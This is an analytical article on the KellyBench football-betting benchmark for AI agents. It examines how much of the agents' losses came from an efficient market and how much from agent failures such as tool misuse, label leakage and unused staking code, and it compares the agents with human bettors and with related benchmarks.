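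There appear to be no newer published KellyBench scores for closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private. General Reasoning doesn't seem to have released results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which were both available by the World Cup in summer 2026, or for any of their successors. The best published average is therefore still GPT-5.4's loss of 7.9%. The claim that the top AI models lose money at betting applies to the models of early 2026, and there is no evidence from KellyBench either way about current ones.

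Later scores may also be hard to compare with these. General Reasoning plans to introduce a live version of the test once models start to do well, which would use different matches. It is also considering switching to "sharp" odds, the prices of bookmakers that cater to professional bettors. Sharp odds usually include a smaller margin for the bookmaker, so a model could lose less money without forecasting any better.

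## How much of the loss is due to a market that is hard to beat?

Bookmakers set their odds so that their customers lose money as a group, and most people and statistical models that bet on the Premier League lose in the long run. An AI agent's loss in KellyBench is therefore weak evidence about AI until someone compares it with what an unskilled bettor would lose at the same odds.

### How accurate are the odds?

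Grady and colleagues cite *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market* (2020) when they call the Premier League one of the world's most efficient betting markets. In that paper, Elaad, Reade and Singleton compared 51 online bookmakers' odds with the results of 16,407 English league matches from 2010 to 2018. In the 3,039 Premier League matches, the odds did not significantly overstate or understate the chances of home wins, draws, away wins or outsiders. Individual bookmakers did make small errors. For 12 of the 13 bookmakers that the researchers examined most closely, rivals' odds helped to predict these errors but explained at most 0.1% of the variation in them.

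This supports a narrower claim than the one in the KellyBench paper. Elaad and colleagues compared only the top four English divisions. They also looked for bias in the odds, not for whether a forecasting model with other data could find an edge.

In *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, a lecture at University College Dublin, Whelan (2026) compared betting odds with a simple forecasting model based on Elo ratings, which rise when a team wins and fall when it loses, and change more when the result is a surprise. Across several European leagues, the ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match results and the odds explained 12.1%. Adding the ratings to the odds explained only another 0.03 percentage points, so the odds already reflected almost all the predictive information in the ratings.

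Bookmakers also adapt quickly. When football resumed without crowds during the pandemic, their odds immediately implied that home advantage had halved, and later results confirmed it. Grady and colleagues use this as their example of old data becoming misleading, but agents in KellyBench also see the odds, which were right in this case.

Machine-learning models have a poor record against such odds. Shams (2025), in *Accuracy Without Profit*, trained three standard models on Premier League matches from 2000 to 2005, then tested them on each later season up to 2021, adding each season to the training data after the test. With equal stakes on every bet, one model made 0.29% of the money staked, and the other two lost 1.10% and 2.01%. The most profitable one made 18.3% in 2014, then lost 15.1% in 2017 and 13.2% in 2020. Shams concludes that bookmakers had caught up by about 2015. Luck may also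 have contributed, because chance alone could easily move the annual return by six percentage points with roughly 350 bets a year.

The models were also overconfident. Outcomes they gave a 60% chance happened only about 49% of the time. A bettor who started with $10,000 and staked a fixed amount on the best model's picks would have finished with $11,611. Staking by the Kelly criterion would have left $9,206, because the formula produces the largest stakes where the forecast is most inflated. Ben Powell of the University of York, who was sympathetic to the study's main conclusion, wrote in a review that it is "exceedingly difficult (arguably futile?)" to forecast matches well enough to overcome bookmakers' margins (Powell, 2026).

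Newer AI models have roughly matched the odds without clearly beating them. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, search the web, forecast and bet on all 104 matches of the tournament. Bookmakers' odds had a Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, of 0.469, and the best model's score was 0.471. But Grok and Claude did slightly better than the odds on log loss, another measure of forecasting error.

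The betting results varied much more, from a loss of 18% of the money staked for Claude to a profit of 10% for Grok. The models mostly agreed on who would win, but Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a 10% profit.

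*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI systems with betting markets and a group of football fans at the same World Cup. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 with web search, predicted 70.7% of the results correctly. The fans' most common prediction was right 69.7% of the time, and the bookmaker BetVictor's favourite 68.3%. These differences are tiny, since one percentage point is about one match. GPT-5.4, the leading model in KellyBench, predicted 65.7% correctly when given prepared information and 68.0% when it searched for its own. Forecasts about as good as the market's would still lose money in KellyBench because of the bookmaker's margin.

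### What would an unskilled bettor lose?

Random bets at a 5.3% margin lose an average of 5.03% of all the money staked over the season (the turnover), if the odds are otherwise accurate and the bookmaker spreads the margin in proportion to each outcome's chance. KellyBench reports the change in the bankroll, so the expected result also depends on how much the agent bets.

GPT-5.4's average loss of 7.9% is about £17 of its £220 starting money. An unskilled bettor would lose about this much on average after staking £345, for example by putting £3 on each of 115 bets, the number in an average GPT-5.4 run.

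For a bettor who always stakes the same share of the current bankroll, the calculation is

expected final bankroll = starting bankroll × (1 − 0.0503 × s)ⁿ

where s is the share staked on each bet and n is the number of bets. The table applies it to the average number of bets that three of the models placed.

| Number of bets | Expected loss at 1% stakes | At 2% stakes | At 5% stakes | Actual average loss |
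|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 (GPT-5.4) | 6% | 11% | 25% | 7.9% |
| 202 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 10% | 18% | 40% | 11.2% |
| 360 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17% | 30% | 60% | 66.0% |

These are averages over many imagined seasons, and a typical season would be worse because a few lucky seasons pull the average up. With 115 bets of 5% each at odds of 1.90, the average loss is 25% but the median loss is about 34%.

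Opus 4.6 lost about £25, which is close to what an unskilled bettor would lose on average. Most of its stakes were between £2 and £5. Over 202 bets this adds up to between £404 and £1,010, on which an unskilled bettor would lose an average of £20 to £51.

GPT-5.4's skill is harder to judge. Most of its runs staked 4% to 8% of the bankroll at a time, and an unskilled bettor would lose about 21% over 115 bets at 4%. GPT-5.4 lost much less, but mainly because of its lucky win on Aston Villa, so the results give little reason to think it had an edge.

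A hard market can explain a loss of about 5p per pound staked, but not how much the agent stakes. If the odds are accurate, a bad forecast doesn't make a given bet any worse. Someone who thinks Burnley have a 40% chance of winning loses no more per pound on Burnley than someone who thinks they have a 20% chance. The worse forecaster loses more in total because they mistake more bets for good value and stake more on each.

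### Why outsiders cost more

The 5% figure is too low for a bettor who backs outsiders. *Calculating the Bookmaker's Margin* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) studied 84,230 matches in 22 European leagues. The bookmakers' margins implied an average loss of 6.5%, but betting equally on every outcome would have lost 7.8%. The tenth of bets least likely to win lost 17% of the money staked, while the tenth most likely to win lost 2%. Economists call this pattern favourite–longshot bias.

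Whelan, summarizing *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, describes a Burnley enthusiast who believes the club has a 30% chance when the true figure is 20%, and so accepts odds far worse than break-even. Bookmakers know that such customers exist and price outsiders accordingly. The Opus 4.6 agent was the same kind of customer in KellyBench's opening match, when it gave Burnley a 40% chance against Manchester City.

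Evidence for this bias in the Premier League looks mixed. Elaad and colleagues found no significant sign of it. Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams (2020), in *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines*, found it in the odds on exact scores but not generally in the odds on match results.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define efficiency. Elaad and colleagues treat odds as efficient if the bookmaker adds the same number of percentage points to every outcome's probability. A margin of 5.3% split equally over three outcomes adds about 1.8 points to each. This turns a true chance of 10.7% into an implied chance of 12.5%, or odds of 8.0, and the bettor loses 14% of the stake on average. At odds of 1.33, the bettor loses only 2.4% from the same 1.8 points. Hegarty and Whelan compare losses per pound bet, so they would call these odds biased.

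The odds were 8.0 on Burnley and 1.33 on City. An agent that regularly backed teams like Burnley could therefore lose well over 5% of its turnover without being unlucky. The bias would not help an agent make a profit either, since even bets on the strongest favourites lost money on average.

Professional betting funds often prefer Asian handicap bets, which give the weaker team a head start in goals. Hegarty and Whelan (2025) found in *Forecasting soccer matches with betting odds* that these odds produced efficient forecasts for matches whose ordinary odds showed strong longshot bias. Grady and colleagues accept that handicap bets would have been more realistic, but chose ordinary bets because the data were easier to get and the results easier to interpret.

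### Could the agents have kept their money?

An agent that placed only the minimum penny bets would stake £1.20 over the season, so it would lose about 0.5% of its bankroll even if it lost every bet. On average it would lose around 6p, which would beat the average result of every model in the paper.

A bettor with no skill and modest stakes could lose 8%, so a loss of that size doesn't show that the agent was unusually bad at forecasting. But the agents' task was to make their money grow, and under the Kelly criterion, a bettor with no edge should stake nothing. The difficulty of the market therefore excuses a failure to make a profit, but it is a much weaker excuse for losing money, because the agent was free to stop betting meaningful amounts.

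In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the closing odds' 0.971. The agent concluded that it could not reliably beat the odds and placed penny bets on 60% of the matchdays. Grady and colleagues credit it with situational awareness, but note that it gave up any chance of a profit.

The agent's decision looks right on these numbers. On the log-loss scale, a 5.3% margin is about 0.052 (the natural logarithm of 1.053), which is 17 times the gap between the agent's model and the odds. Even if the model had been 0.003 better than the odds instead of 0.003 worse, spreading money over every match would still have lost heavily. A bettor can do better by betting only on the few matches where their advantage is large, but the agent had no evidence that it could identify them.

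Other agents had ways to check whether they had an edge before betting much. In August they already had bookmakers' odds going back to 2002–03, so they could test a strategy on past seasons before risking anything. Most did, but many of the tests wrongly showed a profit. An agent could also have started with penny bets and recorded how its forecasts compared with the odds, which would have cost almost nothing except a few weeks of possible winnings.

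Penny betting also shows that the return alone can't distinguish an agent that judged the market correctly from one that avoided the work. An agent that placed penny bets from the first day, without building a betting model, would have finished with a return near 0%, ahead of the average for every AI model tested.

### Did people do better?

To see whether anyone could beat the odds, General Reasoning gave two people a week each to build a forecasting model. It also tried the Dixon–Coles model, a statistical method from 1997 that estimates how many goals each team will score and gives more weight to recent matches.

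| Bettor | Background or method | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human quant | Two years of making football models | 39 | +5.1% |
| AI researcher | Five years in deep learning, none in sports betting | 140 | −4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Average of five runs | 115 | −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of five runs | 202 | −11.2% |
| Dixon–Coles | Statistical model | 249 | −15.4% |

Grady and colleagues chart the results of another strategy, staking 5% of the bankroll on the favourite each time, but they don't give its final return.

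The paper contradicts itself about Dixon–Coles. Grady and colleagues first say it beat three of the five AI models, which matches the figures. A page later they say that Dixon–Coles and the two people "outperformed all models evaluated", but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both lost less than Dixon–Coles. The earlier three-run averages don't explain the mistake, because both models were also ahead of −15.4% in the first report.

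Dixon–Coles also did about as well as an unskilled bettor might. An unskilled bettor who placed 249 bets at stakes of 1% to 2% would have an expected loss of 12% to 22%. Beating Dixon–Coles is therefore not much of an achievement, and losing to it could result from bad luck or larger stakes.

The human quant's profit is the best evidence that someone could beat these odds, but it isn't strong. The quant's own model gave the 39 bets a 38% chance of losing money overall, and so a 62% chance of making a profit. A bettor with no skill who placed 39 equal bets at odds of 1.90, on events with a true chance of 50%, would need at least 21 wins to make a profit, which would happen about 37% of the time. A profitable season is less than twice as likely for the skilled bettor as for the unskilled one, so it should persuade a sceptic only a little.

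The quant's method is more informative than the return. The quant designed about 260 features, the statistics a model uses to make its forecasts, and kept fewer than ten after testing them on past seasons. Several features had worked for a few seasons and then failed in the final test. With the resulting strategy, the quant found few bets worth making, and may have placed no bet or only a token one on more than two-thirds of the matchdays.

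Grady and colleagues conclude that models are "systematically underperforming humans", a claim that AI Directory repeated. The results are too few to support "systematically". Three of the 25 AI runs made more money than the quant, and at least four did better than the AI researcher. Each person made only one attempt, and the wide spread of GPT-5.4's five runs shows that a single attempt is weak evidence.

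By a rough calculation, if the two people were no better than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, they would still rank this high among those models' ten runs by luck at least 18% of the time. Against all 25 runs, the figure is at least 6%. The people were probably better than the weakest models, several of whose runs ended in bankruptcy, but it is much less clear whether they were better than the two leading models.

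Neither person is a typical bettor, and one season can't show how either would do in the next. Both built their models after the 2023–24 season had finished, so they may have remembered some of what happened, as the AI models may have. The quant's strategy scores much higher on the expert rubric, but that doesn't show it would reliably make a profit.

### What the agents could not see

The agents lacked player-tracking data, which would have helped them measure how well teams defend. They also had no live data from matches in progress, and they received each line-up only after the match, although the closing odds may already have reflected it.

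Missing news can make a bad bet look attractive. Suppose an agent gives the home team a 52% chance and the odds are 1.90. The expected payout is 99p per pound, so the agent doesn't bet. The team's best striker is then injured in training, and the odds rise to 2.10. The agent, unaware of the injury, still forecasts 52% and now expects £1.09 back for each pound. If the new odds are accurate apart from the margin, the team's true chance is only about 45%, and the bet loses 5% on average. An agent without such news will tend to see the best value in bets where the odds reflect information it lacks.

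Late news probably wasn't a large handicap over a whole season, though. Whelan examined odds on 1,120 Premier League matches from 2022–23 to 2024–25, a period that includes the KellyBench season. The odds became more accurate up to the final hour, but they already reflected most of the useful information a day or two earlier.

The timing of the odds may matter more than the missing news. Shams points out that professional bettors often bet days ahead, at opening odds, before other customers' bets have corrected the bookmakers' mistakes. KellyBench offers only closing odds, so an agent has to beat the market when it is most accurate.

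Extra information has not given newer agents an obvious advantage either. The models that Ding and colleagues tested could search for team news but only matched the odds. Wang and colleagues compared three models' scores when given a prepared package of squads, news and odds with their scores when using web search instead. All three scored lower overall when they searched the web, although the scores also covered details such as line-ups and cards.

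Grady and colleagues reply that the agents made poor use of the data they did have. Almost all ignored the detailed player data and relied on simpler team statistics. The human quant thought that more work on player data would have uncovered more small edges and more chances to bet. But the quant also considered the available edges small, and found that "using odds with a 5% vig [margin] proved very unforgiving". Better use of the data would probably have improved the agents' forecasts, but they might still not have made a profit.

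They also reply that agents could have made up for missing information by blending the odds into their forecasts, as Bill Benter did in horse racing. If the odds already reflect an injury, an agent that gives them enough weight will account for the injury without knowing about it.

The match between Burnley and Manchester City shows how much averaging the model's estimate with the odds can help. With the margin removed, the odds implied an 11.8% chance of a Burnley win, while the agent's model estimated 40.1%. An average with 90% of the weight on the odds gives 14.6%. The quarter Kelly stake would then have been about £1.34 instead of £17. The agent would still have made a bad bet, but it would have lost less than a tenth as much. With 98% of the weight on the odds, it wouldn't have bet on Burnley at all.

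After the agent rebuilt its model along these lines, it finished the season close to break-even. But feeding the odds into a machine-learning model isn't enough. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro run that lost 63.6%, the agent trained its model only on bookmakers' odds, and the model added random errors to them. Shams's models relied on the odds more than on any other data and were still overconfident.

Blending protects bettors from their mistakes, but it can produce a profit only if their model uses information that the odds don't already reflect. Whelan's result for Elo ratings suggests that simple measures of team strength add almost nothing to the odds. An agent that properly blended such measures with the odds would have found very few bets that covered the margin, and would have bet very little for most of the season.

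## Did the agents fail at running a long task, or at predicting football?

An agent with no edge could have kept almost all its money by placing penny bets. A heavy loss in KellyBench therefore requires both poor forecasts and repeated, sizeable bets on them. In their results, Grady and colleagues call forecasts worse than the market's "the fundamental driver" of the losses, but in their conclusion they write that the test exposes failures "more fundamentally" in carrying out plans, monitoring results and adapting. Benzinga's article, which Webull reposted, followed the conclusion and quoted the researchers' remark that models were "often failing to act upon their analysis".

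If the agents lost merely because they were poor at forecasting football, their losses would be weak evidence of how they would run a warehouse or a research project. But an inability to stick to a plan for a season would probably show up in many other long jobs too.

### How far behind the odds were the forecasts?

Grady and colleagues judge forecasting on its own by subtracting the market's log loss from the agent's over the bets the agent placed. A positive gap means the odds were more accurate than the agent's forecasts. The last column converts the gap into the chance the agent typically gave to what happened, compared with the chance implied by the odds.

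| Model | Log-loss gap | Chance given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 | 1.6% lower than the odds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 | 1.6% lower |
| GLM-5 | +0.054 | 5.3% lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 | 6.6% lower |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 | 7.7% lower |

Where the odds gave the eventual result a 50% chance, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 would typically have given it 49.2%, and Kimi K2.5 46.2%.

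Apart from the tie at the top, the models rank in the same order here as they do by average return. We would expect this if poor forecasting caused the losses, but it could also happen if the agents' conduct caused most of them, because a weak model is likely to be bad at both forecasting and following a plan. The comparison also includes only five models.

Forecasting and staking are also hard to separate, because the Kelly formula turns one into the other. If the edge is the expected profit per pound staked, the formula simplifies to

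f = edge / r

where r is again the profit on a winning £1 bet. A forecast that exaggerates the edge fivefold raises the stake fivefold, even if the staking code is perfect. One Kimi K2.5 run trained a forecasting model once, on clubs' combined records from 1993 to 2023, and found a 233% edge on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the league. At odds of 6.0, for example, quarter Kelly would put nearly 12% of the bankroll on that bet. An agent can lose heavily this way while following its staking rule to the letter.

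### What went wrong in the 25 runs?

Grady and colleagues also went through the transcripts and counted the runs that had each kind of failure.

| Failure | Runs affected, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No general method for newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Consistently wrong probabilities for draws or outsiders | 22 |
| Failure to call the betting tools correctly | 13 |
| No Kelly staking or other principled rule in use | 9 |
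| Declaring the season over too early | 8 |
| Kelly code written but never used | 7 |
| Forecasting model never retrained | 7 |
| Label leakage | 7 |

One run can appear in several rows, and the counts don't show how serious each failure was. An agent that gets one betting command wrong and corrects it may count the same as one that repeats a broken command fifty times.

The two most common failures are forecasting errors. Luton Town had last played in the top division in 1992, so the agents' Premier League records contained no Luton matches. Burnley had last played there in 2021–22 and Sheffield United in 2020–21. In one GLM-5 run, the agent found on the first matchday that its apparent edge on Luton's matches came from missing data. It wrote a rule to skip Luton, but kept betting on the other two promoted clubs, Burnley and Sheffield United, and lost 62.1% over the season. GPT-5.4 handled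 the problem better in one run by measuring how many of a team's last twenty matches were in the second division. In effect, this measure determined when its model relied on the odds.

Some of the rows about staking are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. GPT-5.4 discussed the Kelly criterion at length and then staked fixed percentages of its bankroll, which Grady and colleagues treat as a gap between intention and execution. But Kelly staking depends on accurate forecasts. With the overconfident models that Shams tested, fixed stakes made a small profit and Kelly staking made a loss, so GPT-5.4's simpler rule may have been the better choice.

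### Backtests that promised too much

Label leakage means that a forecasting model has access, during a test, to the answers it is supposed to predict. It makes a backtest, a trial of a strategy on past seasons, look far better than it should. In Opus 4.6's most profitable run, leakage produced a backtest profit of 9,858%. The agent should have checked for a bug after a result like that, but it used the strategy anyway and made a real profit of 21.5%. Grady and colleagues attribute this profit to its cautious stakes. Small stakes can limit a loss, but they can't make bets profitable, so the agent either had a small edge or got lucky.

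Backtests also misled agents when there was no leakage. In one run, GLM-5 found a strategy that had earned 2.62% on past matches and used it without checking it on matches set aside for testing. In another example from the paper, every feature that improved a model's forecasts on the matches used to select features failed on later matches. The human quant had the same problem, but tested for it and discarded most of the features.

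An agent that ignores its own findings is therefore not always making a mistake. In one run, Opus 4.6 found that certain bets on draws would have earned 15.4% in the past, then placed only ten bets on draws all season. Ignoring the finding may have saved it money, because a profit found by searching through old data is often a fluke, and the 2023–24 season had 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97.

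### Kimi K2.5's accidental bet

The clearest failure at running the task came from Kimi K2.5. In one run, the agent built a forecasting model with 18 features and wrote a correct function to calculate quarter-Kelly stakes. But it never ran the script that would have produced its predictions, and it never used the function when it placed a bet.

As the session grew longer, the agent began to garble its tool calls. It sent the same few punctuation marks to the command line about fifty times in a row. It wrote that "the bash command keeps returning empty" and that it would try again with a proper command, then sent the same characters. One garbled call eventually bet £251, 98% of the bankroll, on Burnley's match against Luton, and the loss bankrupted the agent.

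The stake was larger than the £220 the agent had started with, so the agent was about 16% ahead for the season when it placed the bet. Its own quarter Kelly function would have limited this bet to at most about £64, because quarter Kelly never stakes more than 25% of the bankroll, even on a certain win.

Grady and colleagues link the garbled calls to the amount of text the model had to handle by that stage, which would make the length of the task at least partly responsible for this loss. Nothing about football caused it. A harness that blocked very large stakes would have stopped the bet, so the whole system failed, not only the language model.

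Another Kimi run won 62.3% of its bets, the highest share of any run. An agent can do that by backing favourites, but this one had also built its bankroll up to £374 by estimating how many goals each team would score. In mid-December it stopped using this model, later it could no longer call its tools properly, and it finished with £25. Grady and colleagues attribute the decline to forced minimum bets, but penny bets would have cost it almost nothing, so the agent must have kept placing much larger bets without its model.

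Declaring the season over too early did limited damage, because an agent that loses money on average is better off when it stops betting. In one run, Kimi wrote six "final" summaries as its bankroll fell from about £149 to £35. Two consecutive summaries gave the same balance, apparently because the agent placed no bets, or only token ones, for about 18 matchdays. The same mistake would do more harm in a job where leaving work unfinished matters, or to an agent that could bet profitably.

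### GLM-5's three self-critiques

In GLM-5's best run, the agent identified problems with its forecasts but fixed none of them in its model. It rated teams with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each team's strength from its results against the others, and predicted goals separately. During the season it wrote three documents criticising its own work. It correctly identified that it gave every match a 25% chance of a draw, put too much weight on home advantage, and misjudged promoted teams. When its bankroll was down to about £97, it wrote that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning had won only about 30% of the time.

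The 25% figure was a reasonable average, since 97 of 380 matches (25.5%) were draws. But evenly matched teams draw more often than mismatched ones, so using the same figure for every match makes some bets look profitable when they aren't. The figure was also too high for the 2023–24 season, when only 21.6% of matches were draws.

The agent did respond in another way, by requiring a larger estimated edge before it would bet after its balance fell to £93. It finished with about £189. Betting more selectively is a sensible, if crude, reaction to unreliable forecasts. The recovery may have been luck, but it is too harsh to conclude that the agent learned nothing from its losses. Correcting the model would probably have improved the forecasts, but most likely only by bringing them closer to the odds.

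### Do agents fail to act on what they know in other tests?

KellyBench can't show how much money an agent lost by ignoring a correct diagnosis, because nobody knows what the best possible bettor would have earned from the same data. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes a test that allows this kind of comparison. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a supplier's health, change. Each week the agent sees imperfect signs of trouble, writes down what it believes is happening, and places an order.

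A reference program receives the same weekly information and uses it to calculate the probability of each hidden problem. Unlike the agent, it also has the exact rules by which problems start and end. At the other extreme, a simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every sign of trouble. The agent's score depends on where its costs fall between the two:

skill = (simple rule's cost − agent's cost) / (simple rule's cost − reference program's cost)

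In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program cost $6,932 on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 compared with the simple rule, while the reference program saved an average of $2,169, so Sonnet 5's score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

Each of the four models in the test noticed between 84% and 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but their average scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek and Grok 4.5 did worse on average than a simple rule that ignored all the signs. In one episode, DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then ordered so much extra stock and transport that it finished far below the simple rule. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at the port but stopped ordering because 104 units were already on the way, even though those units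 were stuck in the same congestion.

Even GPT-5.4, the best of the four, often didn't use its tools. It wrote about sudden rises in freight prices, but in 87% of the episodes with such a rise, it never used the free option to lock in a rate.

Other tests have found similar behaviour. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving around simple grids described in text. They concluded that some failures arose from how the agents turned information into action, not from a lack of information. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs whose outcome depended on one first mistake. The agent failed to recover in 69.5% of them but failed to notice the mistake in only 38.5%. So in at least 31% of these runs, the agent noticed its mistake but didn't recover from it, much like GLM-5.

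These results make it likely that agents do fail to act on what they know, and not only in betting. They don't show that this failure caused most of the losses in KellyBench. Deb and Krishnan told their agents how the importer's world worked, and the agents could usually read the signs of trouble. In KellyBench, the agents had to discover something about football that the bookmakers had missed, and few had any such knowledge to act on.

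### Did adapting during the season help?

Grady and colleagues divide the runs by how much the agent adapted, either by retraining its forecasting model on new results or by changing its strategy after losses. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partially adaptive ones 49.6% and fully static ones 70.0%.

This comparison mixes the effect of adaptation with the quality of the language model, so adaptation may not explain the large difference in losses. The fully adaptive runs that the paper describes came from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Those models lost an average of 7.9% and 11.2% across all their runs, adaptive or not, so an 11.1% loss is no better than expected from them. Kimi K2.5 adapted least, but it also had the worst forecasts and the most trouble with its tools.

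Bankruptcy may exaggerate the difference further. An agent that loses everything early has little time to adapt, so the loss can make its run look static even if a failure to adapt didn't cause the loss.

Comparing runs of the same model avoids the first problem, and the results are mixed:

- **Claude Opus 4.6:** Two runs adapted and three did not. One of the adaptive runs almost broke even, but the most profitable run never adapted. Depending on which other run was adaptive, the adaptive pair did anywhere from 7 percentage points better to 19 points worse than the other three.
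- **GPT-5.4:** The agent changed its strategy in all five runs and retrained its model in three. In the most elaborate run, it tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most so far. That run lost 32.9%, the worst result for this model. With so few bets, the rule with the best record may just have been the luckiest.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro:** The only run with retraining made a 33.7% profit, and the other four lost 91% on average. But the profitable run also had more disciplined stakes. Because of a bug, the agent calculated them from a fixed £200 instead of its current bankroll, so it didn't raise them as it won.

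It is also unclear how many runs never updated their forecasting models. Grady and colleagues write that most didn't, but they count only seven of 25 in their table. Their descriptions of individual runs fit "most" better. Four Gemini runs never retrained and three Opus runs used the same pipeline all season, which makes seven before counting any of Kimi's.

The published averages point to another inconsistency. If each of the 25 runs belongs to one of the three groups, only a split of six fully adaptive, 13 partially adaptive and six static runs reproduces the overall average. With an average loss of 70%, the six static runs would have lost 420 percentage points in total. They could not have included all three unchanging Opus runs, which lost at most 42 points in total, because the other three could have lost at most 300. At least one of those Opus runs must therefore have counted as partially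 adaptive. If it was the most profitable one, moving it to the static group would cut that group's average loss from 70% to about 57%.

Retraining still makes sense in principle, because a model frozen in August can't learn from Luton's first matches, while bookmakers update their odds every week. But the averages don't show how much retraining would have helped these agents.

### How sophisticated were the strategies?

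Final balances depend heavily on luck, so Grady and colleagues also graded the agents' strategies. A strategy's sophistication score is the share of points it earns on the experts' rubric. The revised rubric has 45 criteria and raises the maximum from 44 points to 52, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

In the published examples of the grading criteria, full Kelly staking earns one point and fractional Kelly earns two. A simple running estimate of team strength, such as an Elo rating, earns one point, and a more advanced statistical method for tracking changes in strength earns two. A strategy also earns one point for treating promoted teams differently and another for taking into account that testing many features will turn up some that work only by chance.

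| Bettor | Sophistication score | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Human quant | 73.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 564 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 848 |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | 753 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | 636 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 734 |

Working longer did not earn more points, as Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models and made the fewest tool calls. The models also rank differently by score than by return, with Opus ahead of GPT-5.4 and Kimi ahead of Gemini on score.

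Individual runs with higher rubric scores tended to have higher returns. About 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored five or fewer. Part of this relationship is circular, as Grady and colleagues acknowledge, because the rubric gives points for cautious staking, which directly reduces the risk of bankruptcy. Differences between models also complicate the comparison, as they do for adaptation.

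The human quant's score is similarly limited, because the rubric rewards the methods that professional bettors use and the quant worked like a professional. The score supports the researchers' claim that the agents overlooked good methods, but it can't show that those methods would have beaten the odds. Much of the rubric concerns strategy design, so the agents' low scores are better evidence of weak statistical work than of an inability to manage a long task.

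### What happened when Opus 4.6 had help?

General Reasoning ran several ablations, experiments that change part of a set-up to see what difference it makes. Each used three runs of Opus 4.6.

In one experiment, the agent had a long research report and more than 30 papers on football forecasting and betting. It read the report but did not read all the papers thoroughly. It then used the Dixon–Coles method more often, although experts consider it outdated. Its sophistication score was 29.5%, the same as in the three ordinary runs used for comparison, and its average final bankroll was lower.

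General Reasoning also replaced ReSum, its usual harness, with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running Claude as a programming agent. The average bankroll fell again. But the agents in these runs also had the research papers, so the experiment did not test Claude Code on its own. Three runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the different harness, though they showed no sign of one.

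In the most informative ablation, the agent was given the scoring rubric and its average loss shrank to 0.7%. Its sophistication score rose to 55.0%, but that is unsurprising because the agent could see how it would be scored. The return is the only independent sign of improvement, and even without the rubric, two of the ten possible sets of three runs from Opus 4.6's five ordinary runs have a better average than −0.7%.

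The higher score shows that Opus 4.6 could carry out many methods it had not chosen on its own, so part of its weakness was in choosing an approach when none was specified. It still didn't follow all of the rubric, and better methods brought it only to about break-even.

### Which failures come from the length of the task?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length by the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need. KellyBench is long by this standard, because an agent has to place a bet and move on to the next matchday 120 times, which takes at least 240 tool calls even without any forecasting. But Wang, Bai and colleagues also argue that an agent that keeps failing at one simple step is failing at a short task, however many actions it takes. Kimi's fifty garbled commands partly fit that description, although they seem to have begun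 only after the session had grown long.

A study of more than 3,100 agent runs found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. According to the study, false assumptions, misread instructions and planning errors also occur in short tasks, although length often makes them worse.

Many of the failures in KellyBench would be just as likely in a short task. An agent could leak the answers into a backtest, misjudge draws or overlook promoted teams in a forecasting exercise that took an afternoon. Agents can also misuse tools early in a task, as Trinity did when it got stuck on the first matchday. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) found that calling tools in the wrong order was the most common failure when agents carried out requests for users. Another major failure was stopping too early, often because the agent was too cautious when the user was unclear.

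Some failures can happen only in a long task, such as abandoning a working model in December or leaving a known error in place for months. The unused Kelly code is partly a long-task failure. Forgetting to call a function is an ordinary bug, but an agent that checked its work would have had many matchdays to notice it.

The six bankruptcies suggest that ordinary mistakes cost more than losing track of a long task:

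| Run | How the agent went bankrupt |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Placed 98% of its bankroll by accident through a garbled tool call |
| Kimi K2.5 | Ignored its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its last bet |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bet without requiring an edge, including 13 bets worth 38% of its bankroll on the second matchday |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accepted bets that its own forecasts expected to lose up to 10% |
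| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Staked a flat £10 each time and never ran its Kelly code |
| GLM-5 | Bet on the forecasts of a machine-learning model and lasted until matchday 76 |

Only the accidental bet clearly resulted from an agent losing control late in a long session. The other five agents lost their money mainly through bad forecasts or reckless stakes, though they had many chances to repeat these mistakes over the season.

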